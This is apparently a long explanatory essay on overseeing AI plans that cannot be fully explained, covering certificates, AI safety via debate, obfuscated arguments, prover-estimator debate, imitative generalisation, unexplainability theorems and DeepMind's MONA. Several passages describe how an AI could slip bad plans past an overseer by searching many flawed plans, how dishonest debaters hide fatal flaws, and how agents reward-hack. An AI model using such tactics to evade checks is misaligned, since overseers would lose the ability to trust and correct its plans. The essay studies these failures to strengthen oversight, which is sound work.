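Engineers deal with this by stating what a certificate assumes. In 2009 a team in Australia published a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not show that the specification is what users need. Designing and writing the software took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, or 11 without the time spent on general tools. A computer can recheck the finished proof without anyone repeating that work. Producing a certificate can therefore take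 more work than producing the plan or checking the certificate. AI systems that write formal proofs, such as AlphaProof Nexus, should reduce the work of producing certificates.

### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Researchers disagree about the extent to which people can check results outside mathematics without understanding them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. People who could never have invented a better battery can test one. If this is also true of AI safety research, people could safely use ideas from systems that are better at it than they are.

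Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about superhuman AI, had argued earlier that year that people can't tell by inspecting a powerful system's plan whether it will turn out well. The plan's effects depend on a large and poorly understood world, and the system can find possibilities its overseers would never consider.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, objected to the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. He argued that people get this idea from problems such as factoring, which belong to a class that computer scientists define as having easily checked answers. Outside that class, the principle can fail. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth's everyday example was the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows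 indoor air out of the building and so draws warm air in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it five stars without noticing the leak. Christiano replied that the loss of efficiency was smaller than Wentworth claimed.

Turing's result rules out a universal checker, but an overseer doesn't need one. She can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops. Such a proof might show that a counter goes down on every pass and that the program ends when the counter reaches zero. She can likewise approve only plans that come with certificates, if she accepts that both rules will exclude some good programs and plans. The air conditioner example is more worrying because the buyers checked the wrong thing.

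Christiano's evidence also comes from checking the work of people, who rarely try thousands of flawed designs to find one their reviewers will accept. A system that does this can get a bad plan past an overseer even if she is much better at judging plans than at making them. Suppose she catches 95 per cent of bad plans. If the system can generate 100 bad plans and predict which ones she would miss, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, assuming that her mistakes are independent.

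A good proof checker remains reliable under this kind of search because it should not accept any false proofs. The grid operators' software is in between because it does the sums correctly but uses a linear approximation that leaves out voltage problems. A system that searched through enough plans could find one that passes every calculation but fails because of a voltage problem.

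## Knowledge learnt from examples and arguments too long to check

The grid operators can check the power flows in the Ridge plan but not the storm forecast, because the two depend on different kinds of knowledge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or a power-flow calculation. The other is learning from data and generalising to new cases, as the storm forecaster does.

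Barnes and Christiano wanted a way for people to find out everything an AI system knows, including the consequences it expects from a plan it recommends. One obstacle is that experts can have good reason to be 90 per cent confident of far more answers than they can support with an argument that they could write in a reasonable time and a layperson could check.

### Why an expert's argument is short

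Suppose a sledge slides without friction down a curved slope 20 metres high. A physicist can work out its speed at the bottom in one line, because the energy it loses by coming down becomes energy of motion:

speed = √(2 × 9.8 × 20) ≈ 19.8 metres per second

Someone without the concept of energy could divide the slope into 1,000 short, nearly straight pieces and calculate the force and speed on each. A layperson could check the calculation for any one piece, but would have 1,000 to check. The physicist's argument is short because it uses a concept that the layperson lacks.

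A patient layperson could learn about energy, but the physicist has also learnt when to think about energy and when to think about forces. Her only argument for those choices may be that she has solved a lot of problems. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes imagined two debaters who disagree about which approach works better and both cite their own experience. To settle the disagreement, they would have to go back over every problem that either of them had tried. An AI system usually can't do that, because training leaves it with the heuristic but no record of how well it worked on each example.

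In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think AI's advantage over people will probably come more from learning from examples than from raw computation. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general. They suggest it has learnt something about which cases occur in nature.

Knowledge learnt from examples could take an enormous amount of text to spell out in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a language model that answers a question quickly using heuristics from its training, where an argument for the same answer that people could check would be about as long as the training data.

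### Judging a large argument from one small part

Safety researchers hoped that a person could judge a huge argument after seeing very little of it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who won.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent then disputes one step that relies on a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the program uses in production, and the judge can look that up without understanding anything else.

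If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the debate reaches only one of them. The judge can still learn about the whole argument, because the opponent had an incentive to steer the debate towards any mistake. But the original proof that debate works assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, so that an honest debater can always find the mistake.

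### What happened when people debated physics

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. Debaters who knew physics argued about problems such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing various things melt. The judges were paid online workers. To qualify, they had to correctly answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

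Better rules fixed some of the early failures. In one, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice at one point in the argument, and the ice with its air bubble at another. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't choose a meaning to suit them. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

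Dishonest debaters also steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under a later rule, a debater could give up a small part of her score to choose which claim to examine next, which is worth doing only if she knows where her opponent's mistake is.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, so some step had to be wrong, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, it could arise with every physics question they had been studying.

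The judge can't simply reject arguments that look long and complicated, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the two sides' confidence never differed by more than about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

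The judge also cannot reject an argument just because it is a rationalisation. An honest debater may have reached her answer through shortcuts that the judge has no reason to accept, so she has to build a different argument for him.

The evidence that obfuscated arguments are a general problem is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on, but hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She added that it wouldn't be very reassuring if people failed to produce such arguments, since AI systems trained to win debates might become much better at producing them.

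### Does RSA-2048 have any factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Two debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says it does. She runs a test that can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. One simple test uses the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. She also supplies a proof that her test is reliable.

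The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims.

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If she guesses and challenges one range, her opponent can divide that range in two and make the same pair of claims again. If there is one factor to find, and it is equally likely to be in either half each time, her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

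He can also make the same complaint about her proof, claiming that it contains an error he can't find. The judge then has two arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it's wrong somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly right even if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice. A mistake in the proof of the test would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake counts in the proof's favour. But in a subject the judge doesn't know, the honest debater may be unable to convince him of such a difference in difficulty. She might recognise a suspicious argument only because she has solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy. To win a dispute about step-by-step reasoning, she would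 then need the judge to accept something she learnt from experience.

### How errors add up

A long argument is fragile if every step has to hold. If each of 1,000 steps is sound with probability 99.9 per cent, and errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For an argument of 1,000 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, each step would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of being sound. Few people can honestly claim that much confidence in 1,000 separate judgements.

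Spot checks help little when flaws are rare. Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong, and an overseer checks 1,000 steps at random. She has a 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent, chance of finding the error. For an even chance, she would have to check half a million steps.

But some arguments fail only if many steps are wrong. If a million-step argument fails only when at least 1 per cent of its steps are flawed, then 300 random checks of a failed argument would find a flaw with probability at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because it is small enough or because it takes many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

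The forecast for tonight's storm would hardly change if a few of the several thousand records of past storms were wrong, so spot checks of the records would be informative. But a single mistake about whether tonight's storm resembles the past ones could overturn the forecast.

One way to avoid obfuscation is to require an AI system to write out its whole argument. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, one system writes its argument in steps that a person could judge, another points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This saves the judge's time, but the first system still has to write out every step. If it can solve a problem in a million of its own steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that number, it would have to write out a trillion steps.

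*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another idea, in which one debater tests the other with a similar problem whose answer she secretly knows. The honest debater in the RSA example could multiply two large primes and ask her opponent which range contains a factor of the result. If he can't tell, his confident claims about RSA-2048 are very weak evidence. The idea works for only some kinds of problem.

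### Betting on where the mistake is

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, a protocol that no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. It has two roles, and each round goes as follows.

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice chooses a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the next round.

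In the last round, a human judges a claim directly. Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong. Earlier rounds compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten must be false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one in the last round and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

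0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing by using a flaw that is hidden from her as well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win this game against any Bob if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power wins on average, even when her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

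An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't make a large difference to its conclusion. More exactly, for some modest number ρ (the Greek letter rho), if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone claims that most studies find this. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each study gives at most a 4 per cent chance that the claim is wrong. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one step always fails, the conclusion is certain to be false even though each step may have only a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

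Without the condition, a dishonest Bob could reject the true conclusion of a 1,000-step argument by claiming that one step is false and giving each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. He would be wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for any step Alice challenged would be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

So the protocol rejects arguments that rest on many fragile steps, whether they are honest or dishonest. This is safe, but an overseer would also reject the honest iceberg arguments unless someone could find a more robust way to make them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions fall into two groups: mathematical claims, which could come with machine-checked proofs, and claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence, which might have stable arguments. They don't know how many important questions would fit into either group.

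The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. "Comparable computing power" also assumes only a few smaller claims in each round, because the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of claims. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and corrected it, and the revised version is dated July 2026.

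### A limit on checking fragile arguments

Four of the six authors later found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims at random to examine further.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the papers don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper picked at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of being one she is wrong about. Bob can calculate these odds from the structure of the argument without knowing which papers are bad. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single wrong paper would overturn her claim that most do, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

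This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. With ρ at 4 and five levels of argument, each debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 debates would therefore catch it with 99 per cent probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

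Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. In the million-step argument, every claim rests on ten others that must all hold, for six levels. Being right about such arguments at least 90 per cent of the time takes at least 800,000 human judgements, so even clever rules require almost as much checking as reading the whole argument. The bound doesn't apply if a program can check the steps instead of a person, which is why machine-checked proofs can be very long.

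Some researchers would drop the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes interactive proofs, in which a single AI system has to convince a checker. Li and colleagues describe one such scheme, which works either when the answer is robust to errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or when the judgements have a special algebraic structure that lets the checker do more than spot checks.

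All of these guarantees depend on the debaters knowing how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn this from his verdicts, and show that his mistakes can then lead to many more of theirs. In some problems, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to *d* × *k* when he gets *k* verdicts wrong. In ordinary learning from corrected answers, *k* wrong corrections add only a little more than *k* mistakes over the long run. They also found problems in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, and real debates may go better.

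### What experiments have found

Recent experiments with language models are fairly encouraging for debate in general. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team describes training models on maths problems with another model as the judge. When a single model was trained to please the judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

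*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and maths, and compared it with consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one adviser. Debate did better, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The prover-estimator protocol itself has done less well. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first study to test it from start to finish with language models. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the incentives still went wrong.

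None of this settles how common obfuscated arguments are, because debate can improve a judge's average accuracy and still fail on the questions with the longest arguments. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings come from experiments in which the judge can't see the source material. A debater there can often win by quoting the right passage, which is much easier than finding one bad step among thousands.

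### Checking what the system learnt

Even a perfect debate would help little with knowledge that comes from data, because the debaters would have to go back over the data every time that knowledge came up. Christiano suggested examining once what a system has learnt, then using the result for many questions. He called this "learning the prior", and one version is known as imitative generalisation.

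Barnes explained imitative generalisation to Filan with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing in snow. A network trained on them might learn to label any snowy picture a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation would look for written instructions instead.

1. A program searches through many possible sets of instructions for labelling the photographs.
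2. People who know about animals but not about breeds judge how plausible each set is, and use it to label the photographs.
3. The program keeps the set with the best combined score, and people use it to label new photographs.
4. A network learns to imitate the labels people gave to the new photographs.

The score follows the ordinary rule for weighing evidence:

score = plausibility beforehand × probability of the known labels if the instructions are right

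"Huskies are in snow" and "Huskies are grey and fluffy, with pointed ears" fit the old photographs equally well, so if people find the description of the dog 100 times as plausible, it is favoured by a factor of 100. The network never has to extrapolate from the old labels to new kinds of picture, because people have already labelled those pictures using instructions they have read.

Biederman and Shiffrar's page of instructions for sexing chicks was a similar small success. Engineers could try this with the storm forecaster before the season began. They might check whether a rule such as "Lines beside tall trees fail more often after a week of rain" makes sense and fits the record. On the night of the storm, the operators would only have to apply rules they had already accepted.

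What a superhuman system has learnt may not fit into rules that people can read. Barnes pointed out that writing everything AlphaFold has learnt as text would be hopelessly inefficient, and that people would not understand the text. It is also easy to cheat with the instruction "Do whatever this neural network does", which fits the known answers perfectly but explains nothing. People could give it a low score for plausibility, but the search would still have to find something better.

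One possible solution is to keep the network, attach labels such as "pointed-ear detector" to its parts, and have people use the labelled network to make predictions. Comparing their predictions with the known answers would help test the labels, since mislabelling a boat detector as a pointed-ear detector would make predictions about dogs less accurate. The problem is then much the same as reading a network from the inside.

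Relying on people's sense of what is plausible can also count against correct ideas that seem strange. The commentators who watched Move 37, for example, would have given a low score to any instructions that recommended it. Enough data can overcome a low score, but it may take a lot. If engineers think a correct but strange rule about storms is a million times less plausible than its rival, and each storm they observe is twice as likely under the strange rule, it takes about 20 storms to make the two rules equally plausible, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the rule is about a rare kind of storm, engineers might not observe that many.

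In 2021 Barnes said that nobody had a version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. Later that year Christiano and two colleagues restated the broader problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the answer. That problem is still open. Tools such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens can express some of a network's conclusions in words, but imitative generalisation would also need the patterns that led to them.

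## Whether any theorem shows that superhuman skill is unexplainable

Nobody has yet got a superhuman network to put everything it has learnt into words. That doesn't show it is impossible, though several writers claim to have proved that it is, or something close to that. Their arguments are mostly about explaining a *model*, which means describing what it would do with every possible input. But an overseer who has to judge a *plan* needs reasons why that plan should work. A grandmaster can explain why a move forces checkmate without being able to say how she would play in every other position.

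### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does with every input.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
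5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are precisely the ones that nobody can fully capture in rules.

"Expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3, the term covers every possible set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has written. The evidence for step 4 is the record of programs that engineers built by interviewing experts. That record shows that the rules people managed to write by hand were weak, but it isn't evidence about rules that a machine might write.

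Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and each entry in the resulting tables amounts to a readable rule: if the pieces stand here, then play this. Someone who followed these rules would never throw away a win or a draw, which no human player can manage. Nobody could read all the rules, because the tables cover hundreds of trillions of positions.

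There is even a proof that a similar translation exists for the kind of network behind most language models, the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, showed that for any transformer that sorts texts into two classes, some sentence of formal logic gives the same verdict on every text. (They assume that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only slowly as texts get longer.) The sentence can refer to "every position in the text", "some position" and "at least half the positions". For example, three conditions pick out the texts that consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s:

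- At least half the letters are *a*.
- At least half the letters are *b*.
- No *b* comes before an *a*.

The proof also works for a model that predicts the next word, but not for one that reads back the words it has written. This matters little here, because a rulebook could include instructions to apply the sentence, add the resulting word to the text and start again. The sentence for a real language model would presumably be far too long for anyone to read. So Cheng may be right that rules are weaker than the model, but only if they must be short enough to read.

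Even a sound version of the proof wouldn't support Cheng's conclusion. If no set of rules describes everything a model does, the behavior left out might be the model's odd mistakes and not its skill.

Cheng also claims that a model can't explain itself because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But that theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from describing itself, and programmers can write programs that print their own complete code. Cheng further claims that if a larger system explained the model, something would then have to explain the larger system. An overseer doesn't need the larger system explained if she can check its explanation of the model, just as she can check the factors of a number without understanding the program that found them.

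### Variables that depend on one another

Cheng has a separate argument about why tacit knowledge is tacit, based on Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Collins thought that slow calculation is the only thing that stops cyclists from using the physics of balance. Cheng thinks that when variables change continuously and each determines the others, nobody can write down how they are related, however much time they have.

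But people use equations to write down exactly this kind of relationship. Suppose the best angle *a* and the best force *f*, in some convenient units, satisfy

*a* = 10 − *f* / 2

*f* = 8 − *a* / 2

*a* and *f* depend on each other, but the two equations fit on two lines and have one solution, *a* = 8 and *f* = 4. The loads on a power grid also depend on one another, and control-room software solves the equations for them every day. Cheng could reply that an equation isn't an if-then rule. That would defend the claim about rules, but it wouldn't be a problem for an overseer, who can check an equation.

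Cheng also compares describing a continuous process in words to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, which always loses something. But a language model is already discrete, because a computer stores each of its numbers with a limited number of digits. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, reports that a small network still worked after he rounded its numbers to fairly coarse levels. He also got systems made entirely of simple yes-or-no rules to learn, so learning doesn't seem to require continuous variables.

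Cheng's argument about scale is stronger. A large language model contains billions of numbers that affect one another, and a printout of them would not help anyone understand the model. But Cheng set out to replace sheer quantity as the obstacle to explanation. Cheng also accepts that researchers can understand locally what causes what inside a model. That may be enough to explain a single plan.

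### A shorter rule must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers an actual theorem. Rao treats a model as a function, which gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function that imitates it. The complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. According to the complexity gap theorem, if

*K*(explanation) < *K*(model) − *c*

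where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then the explanation gives the wrong output for at least one input.

The proof is short. If the explanation gave the right output every time, its program would also compute the model while being shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

Leap years are a small example. The rule "A year is a leap year if it divides by 4" is shorter than the full rule, which leaves out years that divide by 100 unless they also divide by 400. The short rule has to fail somewhere, and it is wrong three times in every 400 years, including 1900. With rules this small, the constant *c* would outweigh the difference in length, but the reasoning is the same. Yet anyone can explain that 2028 is a leap year because it divides by 4 and not by 100. That explanation is short and completely correct, although it doesn't cover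 the year 2000.

The theorem guarantees at least one wrong output but doesn't show how many there are or where they occur. Rao uses it to argue that regulators face a trilemma: they can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. This follows only if a single wrong output anywhere counts as more than negligible error. Rao also points out that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to hold only for inputs close to the one in question.

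Another of Rao's theorems, about functions that give a random yes or no for each input, is false as stated. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But with 20 yes-or-no questions as input, the table has about a million entries. An explanation could copy all but the last thousand, guess "no" for those, and be wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Rao's calculation supports the claim only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. Even the corrected theorem has little bearing on skill. Nobody can learn a random function from examples, because the answers already seen don't help predict the rest, so a system that has learnt to do well on new cases must have found some regularity.

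### What an exact explanation of one output would contain

A newer theorem does apply to single outputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as accurately as anyone likes, the probability of every output the system might give. They prove that for any one input, apart from a constant and a small correction,

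surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output

with everything measured in bits. The surprise is low if the system gave the right output a high probability. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. When right outputs are complex, then, a system that performs well can't have short explanations that are also completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all occur together.

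The inequality is weak when the output is a plan. A program can always produce a text by containing it and printing it, so the text's complexity is never much greater than its length. A plan of 300 characters, at seven bits each, has a complexity of at most about 2,100 bits. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the plan.

If the system always gives the same plan for this input, one completely faithful explanation is "It outputs the following", with the plan copied underneath. This is short and exact but useless to an overseer, because it gives no reason to think the plan will work. Complete faithfulness is therefore the wrong thing to ask for. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving it up and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

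### Processes with no shortcut

You can add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million with the formula *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 instead of doing a million additions. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. In the words of *Explaining Emergence* (2023), "there is no formula that directly gives step n".

His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour together according to a fixed rule. In the one called Rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of these is true:

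- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black, or both are.

This rule, started from a single black cell, produces a pattern so irregular that in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether there is a shortcut for computing the colours in its middle column.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, made the idea precise by defining a process as irreducible if any method of computing its *n*th state has to follow nearly the same path as a simulation. They proved that no such method can be faster than the simulation. Proving that a particular process is irreducible is a separate task. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) suggests that a more definitive test would be to rewrite one of Wolfram's automata in an equivalent form and check whether that version has a shortcut.

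Wolfram thinks that trained networks rely on irreducible processes. He argues that we can trace every step but can't expect a "global human-level explanation", and that forcing networks to be understandable would take away much of their power. His evidence comes from tiny systems. In one, each cell could follow either of two rules, and he wanted an arrangement of rules that would keep a pattern alive for exactly 50 steps. He made random changes and kept those that didn't make the result worse. He found many arrangements that worked, most of them baffling.

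But Wolfram easily built a simple arrangement by hand, with the second rule in one well-chosen place. His random search normally missed it. The search therefore produced baffling solutions to a problem that had an understandable one, which counts against reading the trade-off as a law. Training may find opaque solutions because there are more of them. Wolfram writes only that we can "expect" the processes involved to be irreducible.

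If the process is a computer program, the overseer can often just run it. Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) allows for performing each step faster on a better computer. Suppose the grid system proposes handing the switches to a program that will take one step a second for six hours. A computer that does a thousand steps a second can simulate all 21,600 steps in about 22 seconds, so the operators could try the program on hundreds of invented storms before deciding.

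The operators can't accurately simulate the real storm in advance. Computers do simulate weather faster than it happens, but a simulation needs starting conditions, and nobody has recorded which trees beside the Coast line are rotten or which fittings have corroded. They can't simulate people's reactions either. They lack information, and they would still lack it if somebody found a formula for storms.

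An overseer rarely needs to know the exact outcome. In Rule 30, black can spread by only one cell per step, so you can prove without running anything that after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start is still white. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of reducibility and thinks every irreducible system has them, though not necessarily for the properties we care about. Similarly, engineers may be able to prove that no line will exceed its limit, without predicting the exact load on any line.

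### Accurate or comprehensible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for some decisions of advanced AI systems, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that approves or refuses mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and weight is no use to anyone. One that cites only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

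Two facts can be enough for a particular applicant, though. Suppose the system simply adds up points and approves any score above 50. If her income and repayment record earn 80 points, and the other 98 facts can take away at most 25, her score is at least 55 whatever they are. "Her income and repayment record guaranteed approval" is a completely accurate explanation of why she got the loan. This kind of explanation wouldn't work for an applicant close to the threshold, and such guarantees are harder to find in a network than in a sum.

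Yampolskiy also uses a counting argument. There are 256 strings of eight bits but only 255 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions must therefore lack a shorter exact description. The argument doesn't show that any decision worth making is one of them.

Yampolskiy's ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, without describing how the program works. Yampolskiy objects that some proofs will be too long or too difficult for any human. He is surely right, but he gives no reason to think that the best plans generally need such proofs.

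### What has been proved about a single plan

Sorting the results by what "cannot be explained" might mean shows where the proofs run out.

| Possible meaning | For a whole model | For one plan |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation exists | False if an exact description counts, since the model's own program is one | Not proved |
| Every explanation is too long | Proved for exact descriptions of sufficiently complex models | Not proved |
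| The system can't find a short one | Wolfram's search missed a simple solution, but no theorem makes this general | Not proved |
| The overseer can't check it in time | Depends on the overseer and her computer | Depends on the overseer and her computer |

To show that overseers cannot rely on explanations to approve superhuman plans, a theorem would have to prove that the best plans for some task lack adequate reasons that an overseer could check. A conjecture in computer science would partly support this. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some true claims of the form "No combination of these settings causes a failure" have no short proof in any proof system. Even if they are right, this concerns only some cases in an endless family, and the case an overseer has to check might not be one of them. An overseer may also accept good evidence that falls short of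 proof.

For the storm forecast, engineers could investigate the question directly by looking for a few facts that settle the matter whatever the others are, like those the mortgage applicant had. Suppose the network uses 100 measurements, and 12 of them are enough to keep its estimate of the danger to the Coast line above 50 per cent, whatever the other 88 are. The operators could look up past storms with similar values for those 12 and count how often the line broke. They would then have a reason to expect the line to break, as well as a description of the network. If it took 90 measurements, they would probably find no past storm similar in all of them.

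## What an overseer can do with a plan that cannot be fully explained

Suppose engineers look for a few facts that settle the storm forecast and find none. The operators then have a plan they can only partly check and a storm six hours away. They can reject the plan or risk using it. Developers can also train the system beforehand so that it has little reason to produce such plans.

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to do this. They wanted an agent to learn only strategies people can appreciate, without relying on anyone to spot the bad ones.

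### Rewarding what the overseer can foresee

AI agents often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. An action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so ordinary training favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

This lets an agent find long plans that no person would have thought of, but also reward hacks, which earn a high reward in ways the designers would not want. A hack that takes several steps is hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

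MONA drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

reward now + foresight approval

Foresight approval is a reward based on the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, which she makes before seeing its results. If a strategy works for reasons she can't see, its early steps earn no extra approval, so the reward doesn't reinforce them. This applies to a hack even if she doesn't notice that it is bad, as long as she can't see why its first step would be good.

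The agent can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval accurately estimates how well an expert would do if she took over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator could only match her.

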